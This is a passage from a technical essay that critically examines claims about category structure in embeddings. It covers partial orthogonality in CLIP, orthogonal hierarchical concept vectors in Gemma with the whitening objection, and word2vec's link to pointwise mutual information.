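Normalising by the sampled embeddings doesn't solve the problem, because words drawn from the whole vocabulary will usually be further from "vehicle" than "car" and "boat" are. It also introduces a bias through the factor $1-\rho$. Suppose that unrelated words have cosines of 0.5 with one another and with the removed word. Removing that word's vector lowers the cosine of an unrelated pair from 0.5 to 0.33. If two vehicle words have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and 0.5 with the removed word, their cosine falls only from 0.8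 to 0.73. After normalisation, the vehicle words would score below average because they were more alike before the removal.

A baseline cosine of 0.5 is realistic for CLIP, at least for longer texts. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average cosine of 0.51 between the text vectors of 5,000 image captions. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports about 0.3 for captions from the same collection, perhaps because it uses a different version of CLIP. Liang and colleagues also found that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about meaning, produce vectors with even higher average cosines than trained networks do.

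### How much similarity remains

Independence requires the residuals to be at right angles, with a cosine of zero, so a lower cosine isn't enough. In the example, the residuals of "car" and "boat" still have a cosine of 0.44, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions in 512 dimensions, a common size for CLIP's vectors. The grid shows only how much the cosines fell, so we can't tell from it whether they came close to zero in any category.

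Partial orthogonality requires $p^2 = \rho$, so if the members have a cosine of 0.8 with one another, the category word would need a cosine of about 0.89 with each of them. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number, so the category word must be closer to the members than they are to one another.

This condition is hard to meet. In Baroni and Lenci's count-based vectors, words were closer to their co-hyponyms than to their hypernyms, and a category word such as "months" can have a role that its members don't share. If "truck" is closer than "vehicle" to both "car" and "boat", removing "truck" will lower the similarity between "car" and "boat" more than removing "vehicle" will.

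Research on gender bias provides a parallel. A well-known method for removing this bias from word2vec vectors projects out a gender direction, estimated from differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and used k-means to divide them into two clusters, both before and after the gender direction was removed. The clusters matched the words' original bias for 99.9 per cent of the words before removal and 92.5 per cent after.

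They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It still recovered the original bias of 89 per cent of them, compared with 98 per cent before the removal. Gonen and Goldberg explain that removing one direction barely changes the similarity between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "teacher". Similarly, "car" could have no component along the vector for "vehicle" and still be close to "truck".

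### Neighbours after random projections

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested the first stage of their search for Markov boundaries. For each target word, they removed 10 different sets of 50 random words in turn and kept the ten words with the highest average residual cosines. They compared these with the target's ten nearest neighbours by ordinary cosine, and judged both sets by their Wu-Palmer similarity to the target in WordNet. To keep out synonyms, they excluded words with a cosine of 0.9 or more with the target or a Wu-Palmer similarity of almost 1.

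| Target words | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random words | 0.223 ± 0.006 | 0.245 ± 0.007 |
| 300 common nouns | 0.343 ± 0.008 | 0.422 ± 0.008 |

The figures after the plus-minus signs are standard errors. If the two averages are treated as independent, the gain is about seven standard errors for the common nouns, which ChatGPT supplied, and between two and three for the random words. The same targets appear in both columns, so a paired comparison would probably give smaller standard errors.

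Even after the improvement, the neighbours are far from the targets in WordNet. "Dog" and "cat" have a Wu-Palmer similarity of about 0.86, twice the final average for common nouns. The averages also depend on how one scores vocabulary entries that WordNet doesn't list, such as punctuation marks and the strings "thet" and "sport-king".

Individual examples are more mixed than the averages. Before projection, the neighbours of "poem" included "!", "ya" and "eh". Afterwards they included "poems", "rhyming" and "sonnet", a clear improvement. The neighbours of "eggplant" initially included "potato" and "tomato", along with "eternal" and "e.g.". The projection removed the two odd entries, but it also replaced the co-hyponyms "potato" and "tomato" with colour words such as "purple", "lilac" and "ultra-violet".

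The likeliest explanation for the gain is that random projection removes the direction all the vectors share. If every pair of words has a cosine of $\rho$, removing $k$ other words leaves a residual cosine of

$$\frac{\rho}{1 + k\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $k = 50$, this is $0.5/26 \approx 0.02$. Fifty arbitrary words therefore remove nearly all the similarity that unrelated words share, much as centring does. Centring or removing the top principal components might produce the same gain in Wu-Palmer similarity. Without a comparison to those methods, the experiment supports Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that raw CLIP cosines are a poor guide to meaning, but it is not evidence for semantic independence.

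### How small are the Markov boundaries?

The third experiment tests whether a few words are enough to make a target orthogonal, on average, to the rest of the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues ran their search on 1,000 random words with shortlists of different sizes. The last column of the table below gives $\rho/(1+K\rho)$ for $\rho = 0.5$, the mean that $K$ arbitrary words would leave if every pair of words had a cosine of 0.5.

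| Shortlist size $K$ | Non-empty subsets | Reported mean residual cosine | $K$ arbitrary words, idealised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.345 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.128 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.054 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.015 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

For the same targets and ranking of candidates, the mean residual cosine in the table could only fall or stay level as $K$ grew, whatever the words meant. The search picks the subset that minimises this cosine, and a shortlist of ten contains the shortlist of five, so the best subset from the ten must do at least as well. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless infer from the steep decline that the boundaries in CLIP are small.

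With one candidate, there is nothing to choose between, and the result is about what an arbitrary word would achieve in the idealised case. The larger shortlists do better than the values in the last column, but those values assume that all subsets of the same size are equally good. In real vectors, some words lie closer to the shared direction than others, and a search through 1,023 subsets can exploit this. Running the same search on shortlists of ten random words would show how much the candidates' meaning contributes.

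The printed standard errors of 0.03 for shortlists of one and three words also look wrong. With 1,000 targets, an error of 0.03 implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 between targets. Averages of cosines must lie between −1 and 1, so nearly all of them would have to be close to −1 or 1. The intended value was probably 0.003, which is similar to the errors of 0.001 and 0.002 in the other rows.

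Jiang and colleagues removed different sets of words from "eggplant" and measured the average cosine between its residual and those of random test words. The average was lower when they removed "purple" and "vegetable" than when they removed other sets. For "zebra", the best set was "striped" and "animal". These sets make sense, but the average covers thousands of arbitrary words, so it could be low even if "tomato" stayed close to "eggplant".

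For captions, *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* reports that centring and rescaling alone brought the average cosine to zero. The search should therefore start from centred vectors and minimise a measure in which positive and negative values can't cancel out, such as the average squared cosine.

### Comparing boundaries with descriptions

The last experiment tests whether the boundaries carry the meaning of their targets. ChatGPT supplied 50 common nouns with a short description of each. It described an eggplant, for instance, as a purple or dark-coloured vegetable with smooth skin and a mild flavour. Jiang and colleagues converted each description into a CLIP vector and measured its smallest angle with the span of the target's estimated boundary. If $v$ is the description's vector and $Pv$ its projection onto the span, the angle $\theta$ satisfies

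$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert Pv \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

On average, the boundaries were closer to the descriptions than the spans of random words were. The estimated boundary of "car" was also closer to the span of "road" and "vehicle" than to the span of "sea" and "boat".

A fair comparison needs random sets as large as the boundaries, because a span with more dimensions generally comes closer to any vector. If all cosines were 0.5, a single arbitrary word would be 60 degrees from the description, while the span of ten arbitrary words would be about 48 degrees from it.

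Random words are a weak baseline, even when the sets are the same size. The search takes its candidates from words that stay close to the target after random projections, so they are already related to the target before a Markov boundary is chosen. Words close to "eggplant" will usually also be close to a description of an eggplant. A better baseline would be the target's nearest neighbours by ordinary cosine similarity, or other subsets of the same shortlist. If the chosen boundary were closer to the description than these, near-orthogonality would have helped to identify the relevant words.

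### A stronger test

No one appears to have published a repeat of the nine-category test on a newer embedding model. Jiang states that the method applies more broadly but reports results only for CLIP. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) studies a similarly named property, conditional orthogonality, which concerns whether concepts at different levels of a hierarchy, such as a parent and its child, are orthogonal. It doesn't test whether two children become orthogonal once the parent's vector is removed.

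A stronger version of the test would start with more categories and more words in each, preferably words with a single common sense. It would centre the vectors on the mean of the full vocabulary and report the residual cosines themselves. Most importantly, it would remove other words besides the nine category words and compare the results:

- Random words from the vocabulary show how much similarity is lost when one removes any direction at all.
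- Words about as common as the category word control for frequency. Category words such as "animal" are common, whereas most words in a large vocabulary are rare.
- Co-hyponyms test whether the category word has a special role. After removing "truck", one would measure the similarity of the remaining vehicles and compare it with their similarity after removing "vehicle".

Also matching the control words on their cosine with the members would make the comparison uninformative, because the average fall in similarity depends almost entirely on those cosines.

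The expected results are easy to calculate for an idealised category of ten words in which every pair has a cosine of 0.5 after centring:

| Vector removed | Its cosine with each member | Residual cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated word | 0 | 0.50 |
| Category word that is further away than a co-hyponym | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Co-hyponym | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Category word that is slightly closer than a co-hyponym | 0.60 | 0.22 |
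| Category word that makes the members independent | 0.71 | 0 |
| Sum of the ten members | 0.74 | −0.11 |

All but the first of these reduce the similarity within the category, and only one produces independence. The last row is misleading because removing the sum of ten vectors forces their residuals to add up to zero, which makes the average residual cosine negative whatever the words are. Estimating a category's direction from some of its members and testing the rest avoids this problem.

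The original nine-category grid also averages over pairs, so it can't test the more informative prediction for each pair. If members are independent given the category word, the cosine of every pair must equal the product of their cosines with that word. For example, if "robin", "sparrow" and "penguin" have cosines of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 with "bird", then "robin" and "sparrow" should have a cosine of 0.56, "robin" and "penguin" 0.40, and "sparrow" and "penguin" 0.35. The real cosines could differ from all three values and still have the same average.

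Removing the vector for "vehicle" is unlikely to make the similarity between "car" and "truck" exactly zero. The experimenter can instead compare what remains with the similarity between words from different categories, such as "car" and "hammer". If "car" and "truck" are no more similar than "car" and "hammer" after the removal, "vehicle" accounts for their shared category as well as can be expected. To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter should resample whole categories and words, because pairs that share a word aren't independent.

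If some similarity remains after the category word's vector is removed, the result is harder to interpret than if none remains. "Eggplant" and "tomato" share more than being vegetables, so the similarity left after removing "vegetable" may come from their other shared traits. The vector for "vegetable" may also represent the category imperfectly. Suppose that an ideal category vector has a cosine of 0.71 with each member, and that removing it would reduce their similarity from 0.5 to zero. If the category word's vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the ideal one, and its error is unrelated to the members, its cosine with each member is only 0.57, and removing it leaves a cosine of about 0.26 between them.

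Statisticians face a similar problem when they use embeddings to test whether two quantities are independent given a text. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) shows that quantities that are independent given a text may not be independent given its embedding, because the embedding can miss relevant information. On text generated by a language model so that independence held exactly, every embedding in the study biased the ordinary test. Those tests concern random variables rather than word meanings, but a category word's vector may likewise miss relevant information about the category.

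There is also a theoretical reason to think that a stronger test might succeed. Nava and Wyart found that the tendency of two words to occur together, beyond what their frequencies predict, decays roughly exponentially with the number of links between them in WordNet. If cosines followed the same rule exactly, two words $k$ links apart would have a cosine of $e^{-\beta k}$ for some constant $\beta$. A category word is one link from each direct hyponym, and two such hyponyms are two links from each other. Their cosine would then be

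$$e^{-2\beta} = e^{-\beta} \times e^{-\beta}$$

which is the product of their cosines with the category word, so they would be partially orthogonal given that word.

For a small hierarchy of organisms, Nava and Wyart fitted a decay rate of about 1.235. The rule would then give a cosine of 0.29 between a category word and a direct hyponym, and 0.085 between two such hyponyms. Removing the category word would reduce the 0.085 to zero, while removing a third hyponym would reduce it only to 0.078. Both reductions are small, so an experimenter would need many pairs to detect them. Under the rule, category words must also be closer to their members than the members are to one another, which is the opposite of what Baroni and Lenci found.

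## Do language models encode the hierarchy as right angles?

Removing the vector for "vehicle" is a good test only if that one vector represents the category well. Park and colleagues instead use all the words in a category to estimate a concept vector, whose direction and length together represent membership in that category. Their theory, which covers unembedding vectors, predicts that the concept vectors of a hierarchy form certain right angles.

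### Moving towards "animal"

Since a token's score is the inner product of its unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ with the vector $\lambda$ for the text so far, the log odds of one token against another are

$$\log\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = \lambda\cdot\bigl(\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0)\bigr)$$

Adding a vector $v$ to $\lambda$ changes these log odds by $v\cdot(\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0))$, whatever the text was.

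Suppose the vector $v$ represents "animal" and nothing else. Adding $v$ to the model's representation of "I have a" should make "dog" and "tiger" more likely relative to "flower" and "car". If it also made "dog" more likely relative to "tiger", or mammals relative to birds, $v$ would represent a mix of "animal" and something narrower. Under Park and colleagues' definition, moving along a category's vector must therefore raise the probability of the category without changing the odds between its members, or the probability of anything that can vary independently of the category, such as whether the next word is English or French.

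It follows that all members project equally onto the vector. Adding $v$ must not change the odds of "dog" against "tiger", so $v\cdot\gamma(\text{dog}) = v\cdot\gamma(\text{tiger})$, and the same holds for every other pair of animals. It also holds for every pair of non-animals, such as "flower" and "car". Tokens therefore take only two values along $v$. Park and colleagues place the origin so that non-animals have the value 0, and scale $v$ so that its squared length equals the value for animals. If $a$ is the resulting concept vector and $g(y)$ is the token's vector after these adjustments, then

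$$a\cdot g(y) = \begin{cases}\lVert a\rVert^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A real model can't satisfy the rule exactly. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so the rule imposes about 256,000 conditions on a vector with only 2,048 numbers to adjust. Park and colleagues expect the deviations to be small compared with the gap between members and non-members.

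### From equal projections to right angles

The model's predictions don't determine the angles between unembedding vectors, so Park and colleagues choose a transformation that puts independent concepts, such as sex and language, at right angles. It also gives each concept a single direction, so moving $\lambda$ from male to female follows the same direction as going from "king" to "queen". They estimate this transformation by whitening the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary.

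Let $m$ be the concept vector for mammals. By the rule above, the difference $m-a$ has an inner product of $\lVert m\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2$ with every mammal, $-\lVert a\rVert^2$ with every other animal and 0 with everything else. Adding $m-a$ to $\lambda$ therefore only changes the odds between mammals, other animals and non-animals in the way that separates mammals from the other animals, and leaves non-animals alone. That is a contrast within the category of animals, which $a$ must not affect. Under the chosen transformation, the two directions must then be at right angles:

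$$a\cdot(m-a)=0$$

So a child concept's vector equals its parent's vector plus a part at right angles to the parent's. The theorem also implies that the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal" and to the difference between the vectors for "animal" and "plant". Similarly, the step from "organism" to "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal".

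A parent and child can still be similar. Expanding the equation gives $a\cdot m=\lVert a\rVert^2$, so the cosine of parent and child is $\lVert a\rVert/\lVert m\rVert$. If the mammal vector is 1.4 times as long as the animal vector, their cosine is about 0.71.

Sibling categories should also have similar vectors. If the bird vector is $a+b'$ and the mammal vector is $a+m'$, with $b'$ and $m'$ at right angles to $a$, their inner product is $\lVert a\rVert^2+b'\cdot m'$. This is large unless $b'$ and $m'$ point in nearly opposite directions. For example, with $a=(1,0,0)$, mammals at $(1,1,0)$ and birds at $(1,0,1)$, the cosine similarity of birds and mammals is 0.5.

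In this example $b'$ and $m'$ are also at right angles, so birds and mammals are partially orthogonal given "animal". Park and colleagues say their results confirm and extend Jiang and colleagues' hypothesis about partial orthogonality. But the theorem does not constrain the angle between $b'$ and $m'$, so it can hold when siblings are not partially orthogonal.

### The test on WordNet

To test the theory, Park and colleagues took each WordNet synset as a category and counted every word below it as a member. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary.

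They estimated each concept vector by a form of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction that separates groups. If $\mu$ is the mean of the members' whitened vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the direction and the concept vector are

$$u=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mu}{\lVert\Sigma^{-1}\mu\rVert},\qquad \ell=(u\cdot\mu)\,u$$

This direction makes the average of the members' projections large relative to their spread. Most categories have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Park and colleagues therefore used a shrinkage estimate, which pulls $\Sigma$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix. They note that the resulting vector is similar to the plain mean $\mu$, though $\mu$ gave more scattered projections.

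For the main check, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and projected the other 30 per cent onto it. On the scale they used, the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for held-out members dropped to about 0.

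The test needs held-out words because, in 2,048 dimensions, even an arbitrary list of fewer than 2,048 words generally has a direction onto which all its words project equally. But the split between training and test words is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the lists contain variants of the same word. If "dog" is a training word and "dogs" and "Dog" are test words, the test partly measures whether variants have similar vectors.

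### An intervention on paper

The definition is about how adding a concept vector changes the predictions, so Park and colleagues also report these changes. They added the vector for a broad contrast, scaled to a standard length, and calculated the change in log odds for that contrast and for a narrower one inside it. The figures after the plus-minus signs are standard deviations over word pairs.

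| Contrast added | Change in its own log odds | Narrower contrast | Change in its log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the narrower contrasts hardly change, as the theory predicts. But these figures come from the vectors alone. The change in log odds is $v\cdot(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$ whatever the text, so Park and colleagues didn't need to run the model. They also estimated these concept vectors from the full word lists, so the words in the table helped to determine the directions.

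Individual pairs depart from the theory much more than the averages do. With a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile often change by a factor of more than three. If the added vector has length 1, this is about the spread expected along any direction. Over the whole vocabulary, whitened vectors have a standard deviation of 1 along every direction, so the difference between two random tokens has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The projections of different animals onto the vector are therefore about equal only relative to the large gap between animals and plants.

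Changing a model's vectors as it runs is a harder test, and a direction that separates categories can fail it. Sakata and colleagues could identify the parent categories of organisms in Qwen3 14B with 80 per cent accuracy. But when they moved the vectors along the same directions at every layer as the model processed a prompt, this made the model prefer the new parent in only 12 per cent of cases. Their method also handles names of several tokens, whereas Park and colleagues' method is limited to words with their own unembedding vector.

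### The measured angles

For the hierarchy itself, Park and colleagues computed

$$\cos(w-p,\;p)$$

for each category's concept vector $w$ and the vector $p$ of its parent. The values were close to 0 for Gemma 2B's nouns and verbs, as the theorem predicts. So were the cosines between successive steps of the hierarchy, such as the step from grandparent to parent and the step from parent to child. Llama 3 8B gave largely the same results for nouns.

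Concepts closer together in WordNet also had vectors with higher cosines. Cosines were high between parents and children and between siblings, and lower between distant categories.

Whether these right angles are evidence for the theory depends on what vectors without meaning would give. Park and colleagues used three controls:

- They replaced each category's true parent with a random category, which moved the cosines far from 0.
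- They shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words but kept WordNet's lists. The cosines stayed close to 0.
- They drew a separate random 70 per cent of the words for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The real vectors still gave values close to 0, but the shuffled ones now gave about −0.2.

### The objection from whitening and high dimension

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged the theory's evidence in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, published in the ICLR 2025 blog track. They argue that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes almost everything nearly orthogonal, so the same geometry would appear in meaningless categories.

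Golechha and colleagues reran the original code on two new sets of words. One contained emotions, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness. The other contained five nonsense categories, each with roughly a hundred words such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". Both sets produced plots much like those for animals. The animal words also produced similar plots when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

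The nonsense plots arise because each word contributes to the mean used as the concept vector, and so has a positive projection onto it. Suppose a category consists of $n$ random words whose whitened vectors are unrelated. On the scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, these $n$ words average 1 and the rest of the vocabulary averages 0, both with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.22, so the two averages are about four and a half standard deviations apart even though the words in the category are unrelated.

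Park and colleagues' plots of animals have the same weakness, because the plotted words also helped determine the axes. Mammal words were used to compute both the "mammal" and "animal" vectors, so they were bound to score high on both.

The shapes formed by concept vectors are no better evidence. Park and colleagues represent a set of categories, such as mammals, birds, fish and reptiles, as a solid figure whose corners are the concept vectors. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which is extremely unlikely in 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues also got such figures from their nonsense categories.

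### The example with six tokens

A small example from the same post makes the argument exact. Imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, the letters a to f, in a space of at least six dimensions. Whitening can then put all six vectors at right angles to one another, whatever they were before. Suppose it also gives them length 1, so that a is $(1,0,0,0,0,0)$, b is $(0,1,0,0,0,0)$ and so on. (This leaves out the centring step, which would give every pair a cosine of −0.2 in such a tiny vocabulary but has almost no effect in a large one.)

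Now make up a hierarchy. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". The concept vectors that satisfy the rule of equal projection are

$$\text{blegg}=\tfrac13(1,1,1,0,0,0),\quad \text{rube}=\tfrac13(0,0,0,1,1,1),\quad \text{lant}=(1,0,0,0,0,0),\quad \text{nant}=(0,1,0,0,0,0)$$

Each blegg has an inner product of $\tfrac13$ with the blegg vector, which is also that vector's squared length, and each rube has 0. The difference between child and parent is

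$$\text{lant}-\text{blegg}=\tfrac13(2,-1,-1,0,0,0)$$

and its inner product with the blegg vector is $\tfrac19(2-1-1)=0$, as the theorem predicts. The difference between nant and lant, $(-1,1,0,0,0,0)$, is also at right angles to the blegg vector and to the difference between blegg and rube. Every prediction in the example holds, though the categories are invented and nothing about them came from training.

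The example also shows that parents can be exactly orthogonal to steps down the hierarchy, as in the theorem, while siblings are far from partially orthogonal given their parent. Lant and nant have a cosine of 0, but once we remove the blegg vector, their residuals have a cosine of −0.5. In general, if a parent's vector is the average of its $k$ children's vectors, the children's residuals add up to zero. If the residuals are equally long, their average cosine is $-1/(k-1)$.

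Whitening can't put all 256,000 of Gemma's token vectors at right angles to each other in 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues reply that it comes close enough, because even random directions are nearly orthogonal in that many dimensions. The theorem would then hold approximately for made-up categories too.

### Should joy be the opposite of sadness?

Golechha and colleagues consider the emotions a particularly clear failure. They expected joy words to have negative projections onto the "sadness" vector, because joy and sadness are opposites, but the projections were spread around zero. They worry that such vectors would be little use for steering a model in both directions.

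This result is consistent with the theory, because the rule gives every word outside a category a projection of 0. Neither "bliss" nor "car" is a kind of sadness, so both should be at zero. A vector for membership doesn't have to represent opposition too. To move from sadness to joy, Park and colleagues would use the difference between the two concept vectors, which works in both directions. The emotion plot is also consistent with the objection, so it can't be used to choose between the objection and the theory.

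### What random vectors would give

High dimension alone can't explain the near-zero cosines between $w-p$ and $p$. If $w$ and $p$ are orthogonal and equally long, then

$$\cos(w-p,\;p)=\frac{w\cdot p-\lVert p\rVert^2}{\lVert w-p\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{-\lVert p\rVert^2}{\sqrt2\,\lVert p\rVert^2}\approx-0.71$$

The test would fail badly if all concept vectors were nearly orthogonal, because a value of 0 requires the child and parent vectors to be similar by a particular amount.

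The same calculation undermines the random-parent control. Park and colleagues take the control's distance from 0 as a sign that high dimension alone doesn't explain the right angles. But two meaningless vectors also give about −0.71, so the control only shows that a random category isn't similar to the child in the way the true parent is. That similarity could still come from the word lists, because the list for "animal" includes every word on the list for "mammal".

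Park and colleagues show in an appendix how shared words produce right angles. Suppose that all word vectors are unrelated, with squared length $d$, and that each concept vector is the mean of its words. A child has $n_w$ words, and its parent has those words and others, $n_p$ in total. Only the shared words contribute to the inner product of the two means, so

$$w\cdot p=\frac{n_w\,d}{n_w\,n_p}=\frac{d}{n_p}=\lVert p\rVert^2$$

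and $w-p$ is at right angles to $p$. The vectors could belong to any words at all. This is why shuffling the vectors made no difference when the lists were complete.

For means, part of the result holds even when the vectors are not random. If several child categories divide up all of a parent's words, the parent's mean is the average of the children's means, weighted by size. The inner products of $w-p$ with $p$ must then average exactly zero over the children, with the same weights, so only the differences among children are informative. For instance, birds might project more strongly onto "animal" than the theory allows, and fish less strongly.

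We can extend the calculation to the control with independent samples. Let $q$ be the share of the child's sampled words that are also in the parent's sample, and let $r=n_p/n_w$ be the ratio of the two sample sizes. For unrelated vectors,

$$\cos(w-p,\;p)=-\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{r+1-2q}}$$

With complete lists, $q=1$ and the cosine is 0. With a random parent, $q=0$, and the cosine is the −0.71 found above if the two samples are equal in size. If 70 per cent of each category's words are sampled at random and independently, then on average 70 per cent of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample, so $q=0.7$.

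| Comparison | $q$ | Unrelated vectors, parent's list twice as long | Unrelated vectors, parent's list four times as long | Shuffled vectors in Gemma | Real vectors in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True parent, complete lists | 1 | 0 | 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| True parent, independent samples | 0.7 | −0.24 | −0.16 | About −0.2 | Near 0 |
| Random parent | 0 | −0.58 | −0.45 | Not reported | Far from 0 |

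The value of about −0.2 for shuffled vectors is therefore what we would expect from the overlap of the samples. Independent sampling leaves 70 per cent of the inclusion of one list in the other in place, although Park and colleagues say it breaks the inclusion. This is why the shuffled result is −0.2 and not −0.6. But the real and shuffled vectors differ in this one comparison, and shared words can't explain the difference, because both sets of vectors use the same lists.

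### Why the real vectors stay near zero

The difference arises if the words in a category have something in common. The mean of some animal words then resembles the mean of other animal words, and it matters less which words the parent and child share.

Suppose a parent category has 400 words and one of its children has 100, and we sample 70 per cent of each. If all the vectors are unrelated, the expected cosine is −0.16. If instead the average cosine is 0.03 between two words in the parent category, 0.06 between two words in the child category, and 0.03 between a child word and a parent word, the expected cosine is only −0.03. Even very small similarities within categories are enough to bring the cosine close to zero, because they add up over hundreds of words while the unrelated parts average out.

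So the independent samples show that category members, including words left out of the sample, share a direction in Gemma's unembedding vectors. The held-out projections show much the same thing. The right angle adds little to this, because it follows from the shared direction and the overlapping samples, as long as a child's words are about as close to the parent's words as the parent's words are to each other. Nava and Wyart also obtained near-zero values with independent samples in Gemma, and reproduced the pattern in vectors computed from word co-occurrence alone.

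A stricter version would use samples with no words in common. In the same example, unrelated vectors would give −0.45 and the real ones about −0.09, so the two would be easier to tell apart. The experimenter would also have to keep all forms of a word in the same sample. Otherwise "dog" could be in the child's sample and "dogs" in the parent's, which would recreate some of the overlap.

A study of mathematical concepts comes close to this stricter version. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, collected separate texts for each concept, such as "group" and "ring", and computed vectors from a model's internal activations on them. With Park and colleagues' estimator, including whitening, the cosine for a concept and its parent was −0.67 to −0.68 in two models, almost the same as the −0.70 for a random unrelated concept. For vectors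 of equal length, Gangloff gives this cosine as $-\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the parent and child vectors, which implies that $\rho$ was only about 0.09.

This shows that the estimator doesn't produce right angles for every true hierarchy. It doesn't refute the results for Gemma, because activations on whole texts differ from unembedding vectors, and each concept had at most 90 texts. The vectors were closer to the prediction before whitening. Texts about a concept scored 0.72 to 0.85 on average on its parent's vector, where the theorem requires 1.

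### Sibling categories

The cosines between siblings are stronger evidence than the right angles. "Bird" and "mammal" have almost no words in common, so shared words can't make their concept vectors similar. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors, the cosines between parents and children stayed high, but those between siblings fell to nearly 0, clearly lower than with the real vectors. In the six-token example, lant and nant have a cosine of exactly 0, so whitening doesn't produce this similarity either.

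Different forms of a word are less of a problem here too, because "dog" and "dogs" are both on the list for mammals and neither is on the list for birds. Word frequency could still affect the results, because Park and colleagues didn't restrict the shuffling to words of similar frequency.

The sibling result shows that related categories have similar vectors, but this could occur without the theorem's right angles. Any embedding in which similarity falls as WordNet distance grows would place "bird" closer to "mammal" than to "furniture".

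The need for whitening doesn't settle the matter either. Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappeared when they centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, and they take this as support for their choice of geometry. But for plain means, the size-weighted average over a parent's children is zero with or without whitening, so the difference must come from the estimator or from variation among the children. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a few features, to unwhitened unembedding vectors and found no coherent features. This is a separate reason to whiten, because it shows that whitening can bring out structure that training put there.

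## Why does category structure appear in embeddings at all?

In Gemma, the unembedding vectors of a category's members share a direction, and related categories have similar vectors, although nobody gave the model a list of categories. One explanation is that the hierarchy is already present in how often words occur near one another, so any method that compresses those counts into vectors will capture it. Researchers have developed this explanation in most detail for word2vec, where the link between counts and vectors is best understood.

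### From counts to inner products

Word2vec usually learns by telling real neighbours from random words. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), derived the inner products that this training aims for. Let $x$ be the inner product of a word's input vector with a neighbour's output vector. The model estimates the probability that the pair is real as $1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the pair occurs $n$ times in the text and $m$ times among the random pairs, training maximises

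$$n\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} + m\log\frac{1}{1+e^{x}}$$

The maximum is at $e^x = n/m$. With $k$ random words per real neighbour, $m$ is $k$ times the number of co-occurrences that chance would produce. Hence

$$x = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} - \log k$$

where $P(w,c)$ is the share of all word-neighbour pairs that consist of the word $w$ and the neighbour $c$, and $P(w)$ and $P(c)$ are the shares that contain each of them. The first term is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance predicts.

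Suppose a text contains a million pairs, with "eagle" as the centre word in 1,000 and "nest" as the neighbour in 2,000. We would expect them to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 40 times, their PMI is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. With five random words per neighbour, training pushes the inner product of their vectors towards $\log 4 \approx 1.4$.

Word2vec can match this target for every pair only if the vectors have enough dimensions to set each inner product independently. With fewer dimensions the fit is approximate, and training gives more weight to frequent pairs. On Wikipedia, Levy and Goldberg found that 1,000-dimensional vectors came within 6 to 7 per cent of the best possible value of the training objective, while 100-dimensional vectors fell short by 8 to 39 per cent. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compared trained word2vec vectors with vectors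 computed from PMI by a linear formula. For many words the correlation was only about 0.55, partly because of shortcuts in word2vec's training.

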